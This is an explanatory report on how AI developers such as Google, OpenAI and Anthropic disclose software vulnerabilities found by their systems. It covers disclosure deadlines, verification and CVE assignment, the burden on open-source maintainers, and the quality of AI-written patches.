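# How AI developers disclose software vulnerabilities found by their systems

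## How coordinated disclosure works and what AI discovery changes

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the people who can fix a software vulnerability about it, and publishing the details later. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading somebody's messages or taking control of a machine. Security researchers have worked this way for decades, mostly on flaws they found by hand or with fairly simple tools. AI systems now find vulnerabilities too, and their developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have to decide what to do about the ones in software that other people wrote. Disclosing flaws in other people's software is called outbound disclosure.

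Coordinated disclosure exists because the two simplest policies are both bad. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web browser. If she publishes it immediately, attackers learn of it on the same day as the browser's maker and can exploit it while the maker is still testing a fix. If she tells only the maker and never publishes, the maker can leave the flaw open indefinitely, because nobody else knows to complain.

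Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) summarised the case for immediate publication. Attackers may already be using the flaw, so publication lets users protect themselves and pushes the vendor (the company that ships the product) to fix it quickly. One reader objected in a comment on the post that most home users never see such notices and couldn't act on them if they did. The case for private reporting is that users are safer if a fix exists before the details come out. But Google's researchers had seen vendors cite "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, "sometimes for years", while attackers using the same tools found the same flaws.

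Vulnerabilities also tend not to stay secret. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled disclosures since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. So the usual compromise is to give the vendor until a set date to fix the flaw before it is made public.

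### Who does what

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw; the reporter, who tells the vendor; the vendor, who fixes it; and the deployer, who installs the fix. A coordinator sometimes assists them. An AI developer that searches other people's code is usually both finder and reporter. In open-source software, the vendor's role belongs to a maintainer, often a volunteer working in their spare time. The deployer might be a hospital's IT department or anyone who updates their phone.

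Coordinated disclosure starts when someone finds a possible flaw. If an AI system finds it, the flaw is at first only a candidate, meaning that nobody has checked it. The finder then tries to show that the flaw is real, ideally with a proof of concept, which is an input or small program that triggers it. Next, the finder sends a private report to the vendor's security contact, explaining the problem and usually giving the date the finder plans to publish.

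The vendor now does its own triage, checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how soon it needs fixing. It then writes and tests a patch. A good reporter stays involved at this stage. Google Project Zero (2019), an account by Google's vulnerability research team of its own policy, mentions several occasions on which a first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

Then the vendor releases the fix, and someone publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE record, a public entry that gives the flaw a standard identifier. Users are still exposed until they install the update, and this delay is called the patch gap. The advisory gives users a reason to update, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Much of the disagreement over disclosure is about how long to wait after releasing the fix before publishing the details.

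A coordinator is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer, or when the same flawed code is in many companies' products. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, or CERT, that can do this. By its own account, CERT/CC first checks the report and may turn down even a valid one because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. It helps with the patch where needed, alerts downstream vendors, who have built the code into their own products, and makes sure the flaw gets a CVE identifier. The vendor and the reporter usually see a draft of the notice a week or two before publication. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn the downstream vendors and then publishes anyway.

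### Where the 90 days came from

The 45-day rule is the older one. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. It could make exceptions in cases such as active exploitation, when attackers are already using the flaw against users. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for critical flaws in widely deployed software.

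Google adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline with Project Zero, the team it set up in 2014 to hunt for unknown flaws in widely used software. For over a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date. According to Google Project Zero, the results "weren't particularly compelling" because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google (2015) extended the deadline to the whole company in February 2015. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", since CERT/CC allowed 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, allowed 120. Yahoo already used 90 days. Google also invited other researchers to copy its policy word for word.

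The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model policy for outbound disclosure that allows a maximum of 90 days, or seven if the flaw is being actively exploited. OpenSSF lists Google and CERT/CC among its inspirations. When Google's AI system Big Sleep began to report flaws in quantity, Google applied the same rules to it as to the human researchers, keeping the 90-day deadline and putting Big Sleep in the same policy trial as Project Zero (Willis, 2025). The 90-day figure was a guess at what vendors could manage under pressure and was not derived from a model of attacker behaviour.

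Vendors have mostly met Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Google found that of the first 154 Project Zero bugs that vendors fixed, 85% had a fix within 90 days. By 2019 the share of reports fixed under deadline was 97.7%, according to Willis (2020), and from the team's start to July 2025 it was 95.5% of 2,131 reports. Vendors can therefore meet a deadline when a well-known team holds them to it, but it is harder to say whether users suffered fewer attacks as a result. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

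Google Project Zero defends publishing the few flaws that are still unfixed at the deadline, even though doing so seems to defeat the purpose of private reporting. It argues that a typical report covers one link in a chain of exploits, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the remaining links could have found a usable flaw anyway. That argument was reasonable when building an exploit took scarce skill and a lot of work, but it gets weaker as AI makes the work easier.

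### A simple case: SQLite in October 2024

The first real-world vulnerability that Big Sleep found shows the disclosure sequence with almost no complications. Big Sleep is an AI agent, a language model with tools for reading code and running programs, which Project Zero built with Google DeepMind. It found the vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The team chose SQLite after an entrant in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found a less serious flaw there.

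Google Project Zero published the team's account in November 2024. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent each remaining change with its description and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain unfixed. Researchers call this variant analysis, and attackers do it too, because programmers often fix one instance of a mistake and miss similar ones. Variant analysis also suited the models of the time, because looking for a probable repeat of a known bug is a much narrower task than looking for any bug.

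SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses the special value -1 for the row's own identifier, which is not an ordinary column. The flaw was in a function that treated -1 as a column number, subtracted one, and used the result as a position in a short array. An array has no position -2, so the program wrote to the memory just before the array and corrupted an address it was about to use. An attacker who can tamper with such an address can sometimes take over the program, and the team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

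The agent began with a vague hypothesis about a different part of the code. Its first test failed because the test needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then switched to a built-in feature that generates a series of numbers and wrote a one-line query for the row whose identifier is 1. The program crashed in a function the agent had not been targeting. The agent explained the cause clearly and correctly only after the crash.

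That crash confirmed the suspected bug, but it proved slightly less than the headline claim. The crash came from a safeguard in the test copy of SQLite that stops the program when the number goes out of range. Ordinary release builds omit this safeguard, so the bad write goes ahead. The researchers based their claim that an attacker could exploit the bug on their own tests and their reading of the code, and they did not report a working attack.

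The team reported the flaw in early October and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, within hours according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. No official release had contained the faulty code, so no users were affected and neither a patch gap nor a disclosure deadline was a concern. For Big Sleep's next well-known SQLite find, in 2025, however, SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that only "threat actors" had known of the flaw and that it was at risk of being exploited.

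Fuzzing, an older method that tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to break it, had missed the 2024 flaw in SQLite. One existing fuzzing set-up left out the number-series feature, and another contained an older version of the function. The team therefore ran a fuzzer itself on a suitable build and found nothing after 150 CPU-hours. This result is weaker evidence for AI than it sounds because, as Google Project Zero acknowledges, the fuzzer works poorly on text formats such as database queries, where most generated inputs are invalid. The team thought that a fuzzer built for this target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

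*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it had once found a few a year. By then, the year's CVE records had passed 100,000, about twice the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the security firm VulnCheck as attributing most of the increase to AI search.

### Two assumptions under strain

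The SQLite report described one flaw that apparently nobody else had found, and it went to developers who had time to deal with it that day. Most cases were harder, but the ordinary procedure does need similar conditions. A reported flaw has to stay secret for months, and reports have to arrive at a rate that people can handle.

The 90-day norm assumed that the risk of rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else, was small enough to accept over three months. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the older norms treated rediscovery as unlikely, which slightly oversimplifies the history. Project Zero adopted deadlines partly because rediscovery happened, and Willis wrote of regular "bug collisions", cases where an attacker had found and exploited a flaw before the team found it.

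AI plausibly raises that risk, because people who point similar models at the same code will tend to find the same bugs, whereas people who search by hand have different habits and may never open the same file. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery, and Silvanovich says AI has made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same bug. Both organisations handle enough reports to notice a trend, but neither gives a number, and it is still unknown how quickly someone else is now likely to find an undisclosed bug.

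The attack figures are less clear-cut. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on data from the company's Threat Intelligence Group, reports 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. But the group attributed the increase to attackers weaponizing high-risk flaws faster, not to a surge in new "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. If that is right, much of the extra harm begins after a patch or advisory comes out, and attackers are not yet rediscovering privately reported flaws on a large scale. The count can't settle the matter because it leaves out undetected attacks.

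The second assumption, about the rate of reports, is more clearly under strain. AI has made flaws easier to find, but every later step still takes somebody's time. Silvanovich says that Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times about one bug just to agree on whether it was fixed, and that at the new volume this negotiation is "quickly becoming unmanageable". Those exchanges are mostly with companies that employ security staff, and volunteer maintainers have less time to spare. Models can help write patches, as Anthropic points out, but someone still has to confirm the report, make sure the patch breaks nothing else, and release it.

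This is hard because the two problems call for opposite remedies. If flaws don't stay secret, vendors should fix them faster and finders should publish sooner, but if reports pile up, the people fixing the flaws need more time for each one. Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. Vendors had already warned Project Zero that an immediate cut could expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster.

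## Checking a finding and reporting it to the right people

Before an AI developer reports a suspected vulnerability, it has to check that the flaw is real and work out who should be told. If the developer skips the check, the software's maintainer has to do it.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI announced its outbound disclosure policy on 9 June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), its systems had already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software, and it expected them to find more. The full text, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dates from 22 September 2025. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected its procedures to change substantially as AI automated more of the work, but the September text was still on its website in July 2026.

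The policy covers both open-source and commercial software. It applies whether an AI agent found the flaw, an engineer found it by reading code, or staff came across it in a product that OpenAI uses.

OpenAI first checks that the finding has a security impact. It then typically reports what an attacker could do, which versions have the flaw and how to reproduce it, with a proof of concept where possible. Where it can, OpenAI also provides a ready-made test environment in which maintainers can confirm the bug themselves.

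A security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. This means only one person may examine a machine's finding, compared with at least two for an engineer's, though it isn't obvious that machine findings need less checking.

OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own instructions for reporting. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting feature, and by default it avoids public issue trackers, where attackers could also read the report. It generally stays out of bug bounties, in which vendors pay for reports, but doesn't explain why. Part of the reason may be that bounties often come with conditions about what the finder may publish. A company that can produce reports in bulk would also be competing with individual researchers for the money.

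Inside OpenAI, a programme manager keeps the records, and only people on a restricted mailing list can see the correspondence. Someone on the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, alerts the relevant teams. This is sensible, but it gives OpenAI a chance to protect itself before other users know about the vulnerability. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from this procedure, so a maintainer can't hold the company to any of it.

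### What Anthropic does differently

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, but it covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it, a condition that OpenAI's policy lacks. A human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, although Anthropic also sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

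Anthropic labels any report that originated with an AI system. The label is useful because a model can produce a fluent report that gets the bug wrong, so good prose is no longer evidence that somebody has thought the problem through. OpenAI's standard credit line names Aardvark, its AI security agent, but OpenAI uses it by default for everything it finds, so the recipient can't tell from it who or what found the flaw.

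If Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce a possible fix, it attaches the patch to its report, labels the patch's origin and offers to help prepare it for release. OpenAI's list of typical report contents doesn't include a patch. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about a flaw's severity.

Outside security firms do part of Anthropic's checking. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November these firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic says that "confirmed" includes duplicates and findings that the maintainer has decided not to fix. The figure therefore measures how often a flagged bug exists, and the share of reports that a maintainer would want is presumably lower.

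### The AI Cyber Challenge and its outside checkers

In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' AI systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on copies of real open-source projects. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most inspired by old bugs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43.

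In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined how far such patches should be trusted. They gave the planted flaws, with working proofs of concept, to two AI coding agents running a model from February 2025. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should never have run forever. The model calls cost about $340 in total, and the reading took two person-weeks.

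The finalists' own systems mostly did better, but their results varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with about 23% of the FuzzingBrain team's. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, so Anthropic is right to call its patches candidates.

Reports of planted flaws are easy to check because the organisers know the answers. The systems also reported flaws that nobody had planted, and people had to work out which were real. DARPA counted 18 unplanted flaws in August 2025, 12 in Java code and six in C. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six in C.

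OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), an open-source security organisation, to handle these findings. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a firm with long experience of fuzzing and disclosure, to reproduce the bugs and report the real ones. Woeste, who works for OSTIF, writes in *Hack to the Future* that the aim was to send maintainers only proven bugs, unlike the low-quality reports that now burden them. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues after several rounds of testing and discussion with the teams. In several cases the maintainers also received a patch that one of the AI systems had written.

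Reproducing a bug was not enough, because some of the 27 had disappeared when the projects changed their code after the contest. Woeste thinks the teams probably caused this themselves. They had given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to a piece of code, before the checkers had finished, and the harnesses found the same bugs again. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, had already found another of the bugs, which the project hadn't yet fixed.

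Other findings were real bugs but not vulnerabilities by the project's own standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn in its documentation that developers should expect "any type of Exception" when it processes a file. An AI system that makes POI throw an exception has therefore found behavior they already warn about. Woeste suggests that AI systems should read a project's documentation and discard such findings, which seems like an easy improvement.

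The published counts of unplanted flaws differ. DARPA gave 18 when it announced the winners. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest database, count 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste gives 27, the number of issues that Ada Logics could reproduce. None of these sources explains the differences. Most likely, the first count was provisional, and people later confirmed more crashes and grouped them differently. Woeste's count also includes issues that turned out not to matter for security, so not all 27 are vulnerabilities.

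DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed the contest's DARPA programme manager, reported that by the time the programme ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. DARPA's announcement confirms the prize fund but predates the results. The reported earnings are also slightly odd, because they equal exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, while the article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project.

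FuzzingBrain, one of the finalists, reported 62 flaws in 26 projects between October 2025 and February 2026. The team says that before reporting a crash, it checked that the harness was correct, called the target code properly, didn't bypass a security boundary, and entered the program where real input would. A careless harness can pass a function data that no real program would, causing a crash that doesn't reflect a real flaw. The team estimates its false positive rate at below 5%. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of the 62 flaws by February, so that estimate rests partly on the team's own judgement.

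The team was less careful about secrecy. It sent some reports through GitHub issues, the kind of channel OpenAI avoids. Its public write-up also listed five flaws in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software used on Linux, as unfixed and gave the type of error in each.

### Telling people besides the maintainer

Reporting a vulnerability to anyone besides the maintainer or vendor makes a leak more likely, but the additional recipient may be able to protect more users.

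The easiest case is a maintainer who doesn't answer. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence. OpenAI gives itself more freedom. It may inform national response teams, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similar bodies abroad or the public without the vendor's consent, and even instead of telling the vendor, "in certain circumstances" that it doesn't specify. This could help if a vendor is hostile or likely to bury the report, but honest vendors can't predict what OpenAI will do.

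A coordinator may be overloaded too. In August 2026 CISA's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The US government's answer is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle validates reports from companies that choose to join and merges duplicates. It then discloses the flaws through VINCE, the coordination platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Merging duplicates would help if several AI companies are scanning the same code. But in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had oversold the programme, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

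Flaws that many projects share are harder to handle. If the same mistake appears in a hundred projects, the first to publish a fix also shows attackers where to look in the other 99. Anthropic therefore aims to notify all affected parties and give every maintainer what they need to respond before the finding becomes public. That is the right aim, although it is hard to keep a flaw secret when a hundred groups of maintainers know about it.

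Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives about 50 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, access to its Mythos model for defensive work. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part.

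Those fears were reasonable, but a partner may find a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations run. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, but they must still follow the usual disclosure norms.

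The new terms let partners share findings but don't require them to. A small company without access to Mythos still depends on a partner deciding to pass the warning on. Quartz reports that US banks in the programme had been passing warnings to community and regional banks. Not every industry has such close ties between its large and small firms.

### When no maintainer can fix the flaw

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security depends on. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods and not in anyone's code, so no single maintainer can patch it, and everyone who relies on an affected method has to replace it.

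The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They advise moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

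Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Publishing also let other people check the work. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtler result, such as a faster attack on AES, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

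Only the small group with access to the December findings can check them or report them to the right people, and the official warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not imminent, but they leave an administrator with very little basis for deciding how urgently to replace a hospital's encryption.

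There is a good case for going to a government first here, because it can press agencies and suppliers to migrate in a way that two companies can't. But the companies' statement mentions only the US government, although people everywhere presumably depend on the same cryptography. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and could in principle exploit a weakness that others don't know about. The companies acknowledge that others besides American labs are doing this research, which is a reason not to count on secrecy for long.

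### Who assigns CVE identifiers

More than 530 bodies, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE identifiers. They include vendors, open-source projects, research groups and national agencies.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority closest to the product, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, has another authority assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the vendor acknowledges it but doesn't want to assign an identifier, a finder with the right authority may assign one. If the vendor denies the flaw, the finder has to go through a dispute process.

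A flaw in code that several products share gets one identifier, so that users can tell when several advisories are about the same bug. A broken cryptographic method can also qualify, and it gets a single identifier if there is no secure way to use it. Authorities may not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody expects to make public.

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026. The designation covers software that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes, so it doesn't let the company assign identifiers to everything Claude finds in other software. OpenAI (2025) describes a similar authority over its own products. By 2 November, vulnerabilities found by Anthropic had received 733 identifiers, including GitHub's own advisory numbers. Other authorities presumably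 assigned most of the 733.

The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets selected AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. The company should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome. It shouldn't assign an identifier to a flaw that could matter only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This rule would have excluded some of the AI Cyber Challenge's finds.

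If the vendor is itself a numbering authority, the company must let it assign the identifier. Otherwise, the company tells the vendor or maintainer that they may choose an authority, and after 72 hours it can assign the identifier and publish the record itself if no one else has. This rule alone would let an AI company publish an unfixed flaw in a volunteer's software three days after first writing to them. But the pilot also requires companies to notify maintainers before going public and to minimise avoidable exposure, so a careful company would reserve the number and wait.

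## How many reports to send when maintainers cannot keep up

Even a correct report creates work for its recipient, so an AI developer that finds thousands of flaws has to decide how many to report and how fast. Anthropic's public dashboard for the open-source software it scans shows in reasonable detail where the findings accumulate.

### From candidate to patch

The table compares the dashboard of 2 November 2026 with its first version, from 22 May. The November figures are Anthropic's own. Most of the May figures appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The May split between checked and unchecked reports comes from *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck.

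| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8% of candidates) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – after the firms' check | 467 | 1,862 |
| – directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reported) | 3,635 (71%) |
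| Patched | 97 (6% of reported) | 629 (12%) |

By November the outside firms had reviewed one in six candidates and rejected 6% of those. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, 1,862 had gone to maintainers and the other 4,147 (69%) had not gone out by that route. Some of the 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. Maintainers had not responded to 29% of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of no patch for 88%.

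Fewer than 2% of the candidates led to a patch. Judging maintainers by that figure would be a bit unfair, because Anthropic had told them about only 13% of the candidates.

Between May and November, the number of reports tripled, the number of projects receiving them rose from 281 to 680, and the number of patches rose more than sixfold. The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one also tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, the totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 patches a week. The share of reports acknowledged fell, which may be a sign that maintainers were tired, though some of the unanswered reports were only a few days old.

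Anthropic's 94.2% figure for real bugs includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer won't fix, because the firms judge the findings before the maintainer has seen the report. The firms also see the serious-looking findings first, so their results may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. Echo, a company that works on software supply chains, raised the same doubt about the May figure, according to Help Net Security.

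Patches are a better measure, as Anthropic says, because a patch usually means that somebody who knows the code thought the flaw was worth fixing. But they are a slow measure, since a fix may take weeks to write, and a count of patches doesn't show whether users have installed them.

### Reports that skip the outside check

Anthropic says in its policy that every report it sends "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has confirmed. But 63% of the reports on the dashboard had gone to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

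In Anthropic's defence, its own staff check a few findings, so a human may have looked at some that the outside firms did not. More importantly, many maintainers asked for the raw findings. In May, Anthropic said it had sent all 1,129 unchecked reports on request. In November, it said less specifically that some findings go out directly and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask, so it is unclear how many of the 3,225 went to maintainers who wanted them. Sending raw findings to people who want them is reasonable, but "generally" is a poor description of a check that covered about a third of the reports.

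Many of the unchecked reports were also duplicates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites Anthropic's statement in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 of them. A few weeks later, the dashboard showed only 3,225. In between, Anthropic had found that many of the reported findings duplicated others and stopped counting them, and it had withdrawn some more. If duplicates account for most of the drop, they made up perhaps a third of the unchecked reports, and maintainers may have spent time identifying them before Anthropic did.

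Maintainers also have to correct many of the model's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. For example, Help Net Security reported that Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, software that runs long business processes, as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A maintainer who works through reports in the order of the model's ratings will fix some less serious flaws before more serious ones.

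### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, about a third of Anthropic's figure. Garrity, who wrote it, said Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September. He argued that Anthropic was shifting the work of checking findings onto the maintainers it had promised to help.

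Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 are findings for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little more than a hash, a code that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details.

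It is not entirely clear why the other 412 patched findings aren't marked as fixed. The ledger has 4,866 entries marked as reported and 217 marked as fixed. Together they make 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of reports, so the missing fixes are probably among the entries still marked as reported. Anthropic normally holds back the details for some weeks after a patch, and it may change the mark only when it publishes them. The two counts also differed in September, when Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November, the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15.

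Garrity also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ended its post by promoting its own products, which is a reason to check its interpretations. Some of them are too harsh, but its complaint about the workload is justified on either count of fixes.

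Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reported flaws were still within the 90 days maintainers had to fix them. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had to look for the patches itself and probably missed some. Anthropic's reports were also adding to the workload of people who already had too much to do.

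The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for the reports sent by May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 60% of the reports would still have been unpatched in November. Missed patches might explain part of this, but the third reason, overload, probably explains more.

### What the reports cost curl

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Billions of people use it, mostly without knowing it. His blog is a good record of how the problem has changed.

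In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that most did not identify a security problem. The team of seven still had to assess them, which could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people. According to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026), Stenberg was "fed up" with AI-written reports in 2025, was still complaining about their quality in early 2026, and stopped paying bug bounties.

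A year later, quality was no longer the main problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". People who dislike AI told him to ignore such reports, but he rejected this advice because ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. Correct reports about trivial flaws take longer to handle than bad reports, which can be discarded. Between January and mid-November 2026, curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities.

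Curl receives so many reports that it has given up handling most of them privately. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In recent years more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Stenberg explains in *Category Archives*, the security pages of his blog, that the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage and hoped that outsiders would share the work. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

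Stenberg says the curl project discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but under the CVE Program's rules someone else could then assign identifiers to them, and the project would still end up with the work.

### Sending patches

Finders can reduce maintainers' work by doing more of it themselves, such as writing fixes. FFmpeg, an open-source project whose code many programs use to play and convert video, had a public dispute with Google in late 2025 over reports that came without fixes. Volunteers can fairly complain when a rich company finds a problem and leaves them to solve it. But the flaw was there before the company looked, and users are safer if the maintainers know about it. This is a good reason to report serious flaws even without a patch, but a weaker reason to report minor ones that way.

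Stenberg asks reporters to include a patch even if it is imperfect, because one that gets 80% of the way still helps. In November, a few of Anthropic's candidate patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix.

A wrong patch can make things worse. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two models from 2026 six serious, complex vulnerabilities to fix. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met both conditions. Some covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are little evidence about simple bugs. But a maintainer still has to read each patch closely, which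 for a subtle flaw may take nearly as long as writing the patch.

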